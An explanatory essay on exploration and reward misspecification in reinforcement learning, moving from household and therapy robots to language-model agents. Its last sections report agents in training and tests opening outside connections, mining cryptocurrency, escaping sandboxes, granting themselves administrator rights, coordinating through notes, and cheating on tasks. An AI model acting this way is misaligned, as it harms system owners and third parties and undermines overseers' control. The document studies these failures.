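In the game, people trusted agents trained on expert data significantly more than the other agents. They also tended to trust videos of human beginners despite their lower scores, though the difference was not always statistically significant. With the physical robot, data from experienced humans raised trust under some training conditions, while performance ratings depended mainly on the training approach. Bliek and colleagues conclude that people also respond to how humanlike the behaviour looks.

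This result is compatible with Moorman and colleagues' finding that the learning method made no difference to trust, because the two studies varied different things. Moorman and colleagues showed people different learning histories that ended in the same skill. In the experiments by Bliek and colleagues, the training data could change how the agent moved, and viewers could see the difference. People seem to care little about how a robot learned its behaviour, provided the behaviour makes sense to them. Random exploration does badly by that standard because its twitches and detours have no purpose that an onlooker could recognise.

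*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) studied people working with a robot that made mistakes. Their trust after a failure depended on the type of failure and on the robot's awareness of it, and the effect of awareness varied with the type of failure. Trust before the failure also mattered, but the failure's position in the sequence had no detectable effect (p = 0.72). The number of times the tea robot crosses each year may therefore be a poor guide to how its user feels about the crossings, because one during a penalty shoot-out could reduce trust more than ten during the advertisements.

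None of these ratings directly measures whether an action was unwanted, because someone can trust the tea robot completely and still want it to go behind the sofa.

### Therapy and care

Robots in therapy work with people who may have more trouble coping with an odd action, and whose reactions are harder to read. In *Personalised Robot Behaviour Modelling for Robot-Assisted Therapy*, Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022) developed a learning robot intended for autistic children. They point out that a robot that learns from a user's reactions has to explore actions on its own, which may be undesirable in autism therapy. A therapist can guide the learning and prevent inappropriate actions, but must stay involved throughout.

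The robot plays a memory game in which it reads out a sequence of three, five or seven emotion words, and the player repeats the sequence by choosing pictures on a tablet. After each sequence, the robot picks one of five actions. It can set one of the three lengths for the next sequence, or keep the same length and give either encouraging or challenging feedback. Its state consists of the current length, the last feedback and the last score. That makes at most 63 states and 315 entries in the table, which is very small for reinforcement learning.

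Even so, Q-learning with softmax exploration needed about 10,000 iterations to settle. Each iteration covers one sequence and a session has ten sequences, so learning would take about 1,000 sessions. At two sessions a week, that is almost ten years, during which the child would change a great deal.

Stolarz and colleagues therefore let the robot practise on a model of its users. They recorded 20 adults playing the game, grouped those who behaved similarly, and trained a model for each group to predict how likely a player was to succeed and how engaged they would be. The robot could then make its mistakes with simulated players. Starting from a previously learned policy sped up learning further, but an unsuitable one could leave the robot with a lower final return.

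This moves most of the exploration away from the child. The robot then depends on the accuracy of the user model, which was built with data from adults without autism, all students or research staff. The researchers wanted to see whether the method worked in principle and say that it still needs testing with autistic children. They estimated engagement from head position, gaze and facial movements, using a classifier trained on people acting engaged or disengaged. Some participants preferred to listen with their eyes closed, which distorted the estimate. Mitsunaga and colleagues had the reverse problem with people who kept looking at the robot while feeling uncomfortable.

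The choice of reward can also produce actions a child would reject, however well the robot explores. In this game, a correct answer can earn the robot 1, 2 or 3 points depending on the length of the sequence, while a wrong answer loses it 1 point at any length. The flat penalty keeps the robot from avoiding difficult sequences. If a child gets 95% of the short sequences right, 60% of the medium ones and 50% of the long ones, the average rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. A robot rewarded only for the score then does best by choosing long sequences, which the child fails half the time. Adding the engagement estimate to the reward, which Stolarz and colleagues allowed for, could correct this if frustration shows on the child's face.

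In therapy, it is also less clear whose wishes should count. A child may reject a hard exercise that the therapist considers necessary. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of robots that adapt to individual users, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot which aims for engagement may stick to what its user finds comfortable and avoid the challenges that would help. They also warn against a robot repeatedly overriding what people say they want to meet needs it has inferred. They recommend that users, caregivers and specialists decide together how the robot should handle such conflicts.

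### Why a personal robot has to keep exploring

Andriella and colleagues argue against letting a care robot learn its user's habits once and then switching exploration off. A robot usually starts with little information about a new user, and early signals such as a hesitation or a glance are easy to misread. If it then acts only on what it has inferred, it mostly collects evidence that fits those inferences. The user may also adapt to how the robot treats them, which makes the original inferences look even more accurate.

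Suppose a robot gives memory exercises to someone recovering from a stroke. In the first week the patient fails the hard exercises, so the robot settles on the easy ones. Three months later the patient could manage the hard ones, but the robot never offers them. It predicts that the patient will complete the easy exercises, and it is right 98% of the time. That is its highest accuracy so far, but it doesn't measure whether the patient can now do the hard exercises.

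Andriella and colleagues point out that checks inside the system tend to miss this kind of error because they count accurate predictions as success. The damage can build up over a long course of therapy or education, since a robot that underestimates people may hold back their progress. They base their argument on earlier research and expert debates at a series of workshops, and do not test it in an experiment. The same mechanism left the tea robot stuck on route B after it met the sleeping dog, except that here the user has changed.

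The review recommends that robots keep a "calibrated" degree of exploration for as long as they are in use. A robot can occasionally try another strategy, introduce new material, or ask the user whether an old assumption still holds. Asking takes some of the user's time, but it lets the robot learn about an action without first carrying it out. For autistic children and others who find unpredictability stressful, the review recommends bounded exploration, in which the robot introduces novelty gradually and openly, with help from caregivers or clinicians where appropriate.

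A bounded scheme can differ greatly from ordinary random exploration. Suppose the robot in the memory game has settled on three-word sequences for a particular child. With ε-greedy choice among its five actions and ε = 0.1, it would jump straight to seven words on 2% of sequences, and so at least once in about 18% of ten-sequence sessions. A bounded scheme could rule out that jump. The robot might instead offer one five-word sequence in every second session, always at the same point, after the therapist has told the child that a longer one is coming.

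Such a schedule makes the exploration predictable, but it also slows the robot's learning. If the child can now repeat five words 70% of the time, a single test has a 30% chance of failing, and two tests both fail 9% of the time. The robot needs several tries, spread over weeks, to tell whether the child is ready for longer sequences. If the child is not ready, most of those tries will fail.

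## Why can a robot that learned perfectly still decide against its user's wishes?

Suppose the tea robot has finished learning under its original reward, and every estimate in its table is correct. It always takes route A, in front of the television, because route A earns 10 points and route B, behind the sofa, earns 8.

Now suppose a blocked screen bothers the user as much as five extra seconds of waiting. A delivery by route A is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the user, and a delivery by route B is still worth 8. The robot makes the wrong choice on every trip, and the user loses 3 points each time.

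### What the convergence theorem covers

The action values in Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem satisfy

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The user's annoyance could enter this equation only through R, and the engineers left it out of R. The theorem therefore holds for the tea robot, and the policy it calls best is the one that crosses in front of the screen.

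More training makes the robot more likely to make this choice. Suppose trip times vary, the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the robot averages the returns it has had from each route. The probability that A has the higher average is about 69% after two trips by each route, 84% after eight, and 99.4% after 50. The expected value to the user of the robot's preferred route falls from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 5.0, so this user would be better off with a robot that had learned less.

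*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also distinguished accidents that happen because an agent is still learning from those that happen because the designer chose the wrong objective. It noted that a wrong objective can do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

### A penalty for crossing

The obvious fix is to subtract p points each time the robot crosses in front of the screen. Route A then earns 10 − p points, so the robot switches to route B if p is greater than 2. Penalties of 3, 5 and 100 all produce the same decision, so as long as both routes take their usual time, the engineers don't need to know exactly how much the user minds.

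But if a laundry basket behind the sofa slows route B to 14 seconds, B returns 6. The user still prefers B, because A is worth only 5 to them. A robot with a penalty of 3 values A at 7, so it takes A. In general, a robot with penalty p goes round whenever the detour adds fewer than p seconds, and this user wants it to go round whenever the detour adds fewer than five. With p = 3, the robot crosses when the detour would add three to five seconds, although the user wants it to go round. With p = 100, it would accept a detour of a minute and a half, which the user would not want.

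The problem is harder when other people are involved. No fixed penalty suits both the user and their partner, who knits in front of the television and doesn't mind the crossings at all. Route A is worth the full 10 points to the partner, who therefore loses 2 points per trip if the penalty is above 2. If it is below 2, the user loses 3 points per trip.

If the robot can recognise who is on the sofa, the engineers can include this in the state and apply the penalty only for the person who minds. They also need a rule for evenings when both people are there. If they add the two people's values, A scores 5 + 10 = 15 and B scores 8 + 8 = 16, so the robot should go round. The first user may not mind the robot crossing during advertisements, in which case it also has to recognise those.

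Hayes and Marge (2020), in *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, describe a similar problem with a robot that explores buildings on spoken instructions. If the robot is told to survey a room and send pictures, one picture from the spot with the widest view could satisfy a user in a hurry, while a more careful user might want several from different angles. Both users could give the same instruction, so the instruction alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. Hayes and Marge planned to use people's spoken corrections as a source of reward, but had no results yet.

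### What people forget to penalize

A designer can easily add a penalty for blocking a screen once somebody has complained about it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance.

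A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a value of zero, so the agent may cause serious damage for a tiny gain. If the tea robot can save half a second by cutting a corner and breaking a vase, it scores half a point more under its original reward by doing so. Such side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

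People also leave out rules they follow without thinking. Few would tell a human helper not to serve food with a fork that has just been on the floor. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The size of the penalty matters because the robot will weigh it against time. If serving a dirty fork loses 10 points, and washing it takes 30 seconds at a loss of 1 point per second, the robot serves the dirty fork.

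One general remedy would be to penalize the robot for any change to the environment. The simplest version measures how far the current state is from the initial one, but a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that other people make. It might put a cushion back every time the user moved it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive. Passive behavior is hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while it holds a heavy box may drop it.

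Neither version would help the television viewer much. Once the robot has crossed the room, every object is where it would have been anyway, even though the user missed seeing a goal.

### Harm that an average hides

A manufacturer with many customers might set the penalty to suit the average user. Suppose a crossing lowers a trip's value by 5 points for 30% of users and doesn't affect the rest. The average reduction is 1.5 points, so route A has an average value of 8.5, against 8 for route B. The best policy on average is therefore to cross in every home, which leaves 30% of users worse off on every trip than they would be with route B.

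Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to take these people into account. They compare the outcome of an action with what the same person would have experienced under a reference action. The *harm rate* is the share of people who do worse:

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

Here x is the person's current state, a is the action, a′ is the reference action, and Y(a) is the outcome that the person would have under action a. The agent then maximises the outcome minus a penalty for harm:

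R(a) = Y(a) − β × HR(x; a, a′)

The weight β sets how much average benefit the designers will give up to avoid harm. If route B is the reference, the harm rate of route A is 0.3, and any β above about 1.7 makes B the better choice.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total only to 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

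The harm rate is difficult to measure because nobody experiences both outcomes. Data can show how people fare on average under each action, but not how the two outcomes go together in the same person. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation, ρ. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is

Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. Suppose the means are 10 and 8 and both standard deviations are 4. With ρ = 0, the action harms 36% of people. With ρ = 0.5 it harms 31%, and with ρ = 0.9 only 13%. The same data fit all three figures, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

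They also tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A learner that ignored harm reached an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 27%. With β = 3 and an assumed correlation of zero, the average outcome fell by about an eighth, to 5.32, and the estimated harm rate fell by more than half, to 12%. Both learners did better than the treatments recorded in the data, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

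The method protects people only from harms that the measured outcome includes. If the manufacturer measures only delivery time, route A gives every user a better outcome than route B, so route A's harm rate is zero.

### Behaviours that a reward cannot express

Somebody could have added each omission so far to the reward, but Abel and colleagues proved that the standard kind of reward cannot express every behaviour that people might want. These *Markov* rewards depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything that happened earlier. For some sets of acceptable behaviours, no Markov reward ranks those behaviours above all others.

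Suppose the tea robot makes two trips every evening, and the user wants it to take a different route each time so that the carpet wears evenly. The acceptable plans are AB and BA, and the unacceptable ones are AA and BB. Call the reward for taking A on the first trip A₁, and so on, and count all rewards equally. The returns are then:

- AB: A₁ + B₂
- BA: B₁ + A₂
- AA: A₁ + A₂
- BB: B₁ + B₂

The two acceptable returns add up to A₁ + A₂ + B₁ + B₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The engineers therefore can't choose numbers that give both acceptable plans higher returns than both unacceptable plans. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states.

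Engineers can reward one acceptable plan, but this can fail when the robot is unable to follow it. If they give a point for A on the first trip and a point for B on the second, the robot follows AB and the user is satisfied. But if the dog blocks route A on the first trip, the robot has to take B. It still earns a point for B on the second trip, so it follows BB.

The engineers can fix this by adding the previous route to the robot's state and penalizing a repeat. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a response to such results, reports that a richer state can resolve a counterexample of this kind. The drawback is a larger state. With two routes and a wish that depends on the order of the last ten trips, the robot would need to distinguish 1,024 histories and learn what to do after each.

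Another option is to use several scores instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a reward with several dimensions can characterise any set of policies that involve no chance, apart from degenerate cases. In the carpet example, one score could count trips by route A and the other could count trips by route B. A plan would be acceptable if both scores were at least 1.

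Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Random sets may not resemble what people want from robots, so we can't infer from this result how often a real user's wishes would have no suitable reward.

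Another of their theorems shows that a reward may exist for the desired behaviour in each of several environments, even though no single reward works in all of them. A manufacturer that has tested a reward in one home may therefore need to change it for the next, even if both families want the same thing.

### How exploration finds loopholes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

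The same can happen to the tea robot if the engineers try to speed up its learning by giving it 3 bonus points each time it reaches a mark halfway along its route. On one trip, a random action might take the robot a step back from the mark, after which it steps forward and collects the bonus again. The two steps take two seconds and lose 2 points, so the robot gains 1 point overall. The update raises its estimate for stepping back at the mark, and further updates raise it until it is the highest of any action there. With a discount rate of 0.99 per second, going back and forth forever is worth about 49 points from the mark and delivering the tea only about 14, so a robot that has learned these values perfectly never delivers the tea.

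Engineers call such a bonus a *shaping reward*. It does no harm if the robot loses the same amount, with a small correction for discounting, whenever it leaves the mark, because a loop then earns nothing extra. Shaping rewards with this property are called potential-based. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for hitting targets in the boat race were a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and they changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

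The robot can find a loophole without understanding the reward, as long as it stumbles on the loophole often enough for its estimates to rise. If a random deviation reveals a loophole on one trip in 1,000, an engineer who watches 100 trips has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Over 10,000 training trips, the robot has a 99.995% chance of finding it at least once. A robot that explores as thoroughly as the convergence theorem requires will eventually learn the value of every loophole within its reach. A robot that explores less might miss some loopholes, but it could also miss good routes.

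### Stronger agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit such flaws more. They built nine faulty rewards, called *proxies*, in four simulations. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the *true reward*, which represented what the designers wanted. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

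| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger agents? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid restrictions | Too little weight on health | No | No |
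| Covid restrictions | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting replaces points | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to join a busy road. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the agent for a proxy, high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 30 and the average rises to 28.5, but the passenger in the stopped car never finishes the commute.

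Larger networks were only one way to make an agent more capable. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In *Riverraid*, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused such a fall. The tea robot is a smaller example of the same effect of training.

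The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, and agents still exploited the difference. So even if two measures usually rise together, a designer can't assume that they will when an agent maximises one of them. The sudden shifts also make it risky to predict a large agent's behaviour from a small one's. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller agent. Each of the several detectors they report did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

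Two of the five falls in true reward depend on a debatable choice of that reward. In the Covid simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular, but some citizens would welcome them. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward counted only money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, and many patients would gladly pay for more than that to avoid one. The traffic results are harder to dispute, because hardly anyone wants to be stuck on a ramp.

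In four of the nine cases, larger agents did no worse by the true reward, so these experiments don't show that every flaw in a reward leads to trouble. In the *Riverraid* variant that rewarded survival without shooting, better flying also earned more points because the plane passed more checkpoints. Still, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

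### Would a complete reward solve the problem?

One could argue that all these failures come from badly written rewards, and that perfect learning would give the user what they want if the engineers included everything the user cares about, with the right weights. This is true for the tea robot. With a penalty of 5 that applies exactly when a crossing bothers somebody, the robot's values match the user's, so the convergence theorem implies that it will learn to make the decisions the user wants. The limits that Abel and colleagues found on what rewards can express don't refute the argument either, since a richer state can often remove them.

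Such a reward is difficult to write and to measure. Suppose the engineers apply the 5-point penalty only when the television is on, and the robot can send infrared signals. If switching the television off takes one second, the robot can switch it off, cross in front of the screen without a penalty and earn a return of 20 − 11 = 9, which beats route B. The user would much rather the robot blocked the screen for a moment. The engineers can also penalize switching the television off, but they first have to think of it or see it happen.

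A reward also has to rely on something the robot can sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. Annoyance is harder to detect than dirt. The humanoid robot missed the discomfort of people who stood still and kept looking at it. Engineers can train a reward model on people's judgements instead of writing the reward by hand, but the judgements and the model can also have gaps.

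A nearly complete reward may still be unsafe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy reward and the true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including those that involve chance, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

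A change in the robot's behaviour can raise the proxy value and lower the user's value, even when both measures rank the routes in the same order. Suppose the tea robot has a third route, C, which goes through the hall, takes 16 seconds and disturbs nobody, for a return of 4. With a crossing penalty of 3, the proxy values are 7 for A, 8 for B and 4 for C, and the user's values are 5, 8 and 4. Both measures rank B first, A second and C last. A robot that chooses between B and C by tossing a coin averages 6 on both measures. If it switches to always taking A, the proxy value rises to 7 and the user's value falls to 5.

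This is a strict standard, and failing it doesn't make the final policy bad. Route B is still best under both rewards, so a robot that learns perfectly will please its user. But an engineer can't take a rise in the proxy reward during training as proof that the user is better off. If the agent chooses only among policies that involve no randomness, useful pairs of rewards that are not hackable always exist.

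The harm an incomplete reward can cause depends on what the agent can do. The tea robot has only two routes, so its user loses at most 3 points a trip. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world in which a person cares about several things and resources are limited. An agent whose objective counts only some of those things may take resources from the rest. They give the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective endlessly makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

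They also show that the person can do better by making the objective refer to the full state of the world, or by revising it over time. Revision is more practical for a household because nobody has to foresee everything. If the user complains after the first crossing and the engineers add a suitable penalty that evening, the loss from the omission is 3 points. Revision works less well for the vase, which is already broken by the time anyone complains.

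## What have language-model agents done in training that nobody asked for?

Robots that explore with motor noise mostly twitch, but a language-model agent starts reinforcement learning with far more skill. In such an agent, a language model writes commands, a computer carries them out, and the model reads the results before it writes the next command. The model has usually learned before then, from text and code, how to install software, search a network and start a server, so an unusual action can be a competent plan.

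### Exploring by sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is all the text so far, including the task, its own commands and the computer's output. The network scores every possible next token, and the agent picks one by Boltzmann exploration, using these scores in place of action values. Because the agent picks each token at random in this way, it makes different attempts at the same task, and engineers don't have to add random moves.

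Each draw also depends on the tokens before it, which is the biggest difference between the agent and a shaking robot arm. Suppose a command is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Picking tokens uniformly at random would produce that command once in 10^100 tries. Now suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the command and, because of its training, a 99% chance of getting each later token right. Once it has started, it finishes the command 83% of the time, so one unlikely first token is usually enough to produce the whole command.

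Like the tea robot's loopholes, such plans can be too rare for an engineer to notice in a sample of episodes but still occur several times in a long training run.

After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. In the simplest version, every command in an attempt gets the same credit, so if one of eight attempts passes the tests, all its commands become more likely, including any that had nothing to do with passing.

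### The ROME case

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other computer tasks. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that during training, ROME took actions that no task had called for.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the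 traffic.

In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside computer. The team also found it using the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised costs. According to the team, the task instructions asked for neither action, and the agent needed neither to complete its tasks inside the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

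The team responded by changing the training data. It sorted the problems in its logs into three groups: safety and security, staying within set limits, and honesty that people can check. It then built ordinary tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. For each kind of task, it produced example solutions that avoided the unsafe step, for later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's questions.

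### Was reinforcement learning the cause?

The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" normally means useful as a step towards a goal, and it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent pass a software test. An action that doesn't affect the score appears in both good and bad attempts, so over many episodes the increases and decreases in its probability should roughly cancel. An outside connection is easier to explain, since it might let the agent fetch something the task didn't provide.

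A looser version of the explanation is more plausible. If training often rewards the agent for installing programs and using whatever resources it finds, the agent may learn a general habit of doing so that sometimes extends to mining. The timing of the alerts fits this explanation, but also at least two others.

One possible explanation is that ROME could already do these things before reinforcement learning began. The team had trained it on about 500 billion tokens of mostly programming material, then on about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour from stronger models working in simulated environments. Sampling may simply have brought out behaviour the model had learned from that data.

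The other possibility is that something in the task files caused the traffic. Programming tasks can involve outside software packages, and a malicious package can start mining as soon as an agent installs it. The logs would still show the agent running the command that led to the traffic. The team says it later built dangers such as malicious files and vulnerable packages into its test tasks, so it knew of the general risk.

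| Possible cause | The model before reinforcement learning | During reinforcement learning | After engineers replace the suspect files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | Already takes the actions | The rate stays about level | The actions continue |
| Reinforcement learning | Rarely or never takes them | The rate rises as training continues | The actions continue |
| Malicious task files | Triggers the same traffic on the same tasks | The rate follows the mix of tasks | The traffic stops |

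The most useful test would be to run the earlier version of ROME on the same tasks in the same sandbox. The team's account of the incident includes neither this comparison nor the rate of the actions over time. The test could require a lot of computing, because if an action occurs in one episode in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could also check whether episodes with the action scored better than other attempts at the same task, which would show whether the reward directly reinforced it.

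The team's remedy also can't show which explanation is correct, because examples of safe behaviour might make the agent less likely to mine cryptocurrency or install a suspicious package under any of them.

### Training runs with better records

OpenAI has published some of the kinds of evidence that are missing for ROME. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs from May and June 2026 in which agents got around limits on internet access and on communication with each other. Some of the agents faced tasks that they could not complete as intended. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

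The technical report that OpenAI published alongside this account includes cases in which unwanted actions earned reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward, which made the behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, which also earned a reward.

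OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. During one training run, agents probed the surrounding systems more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents carried over a habit from tasks where it had given them a tool for working together.

This is stronger evidence than matching timestamps because it links particular actions to reward and tracks how often they occurred during training. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the account of the May and June training runs rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

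The agents' notes make the rising rates harder to interpret, because agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In OpenAI's runs, other agents' notes helped agents first reach the internet through the shared store. Some of the increase may therefore have come from what agents could read, and the rest from what the reward had taught them.

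In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It did no real damage because another language model made up the results of its commands. The same model before this training misbehaved less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models.

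The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but it used an unusually flawed set of tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its normal training mix in April 2026, it flagged just over a tenth of the environments, and some of those were merely broken or wrongly set up. The experiment makes the ROME team's explanation more believable, but it can't show what happened to ROME.

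Anthropic had also seen milder unwanted behavior in an ordinary training run in February 2026. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the training environments.

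### Why two companies paused training

Both companies paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026. The incidents that led them to do so happened mainly in evaluations, where engineers test what a model can do. An agent still samples its actions during an evaluation, but the results do not update its policy, so incidents there are not evidence about exploration in training.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The break-in took place during testing, but the model mainly responsible had come out of the training runs in which agents learned to use unofficial channels, so what it learned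 there may have contributed.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that date. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a forthcoming model called Astra might be dangerously capable at cyberattacks, though it said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the company described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

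On August 31, Anthropic said it had made a narrower pause, stopping its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. Most of the training had resumed by then. In the Axios article *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it had wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

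Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the incidents behind this pause. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests run with an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. A fourth, similar incident came to light later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

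Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other incident as serious as the four with its partner. It also looked for the origin of one of the faults involved, a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. The tendency appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

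### How often finished models cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between released models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives nine of the 20 results.

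| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 alone. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and two of Google's models are almost 55 percentage points apart. Evidently, it is possible to build a capable agent that doesn't cheat at a high rate.

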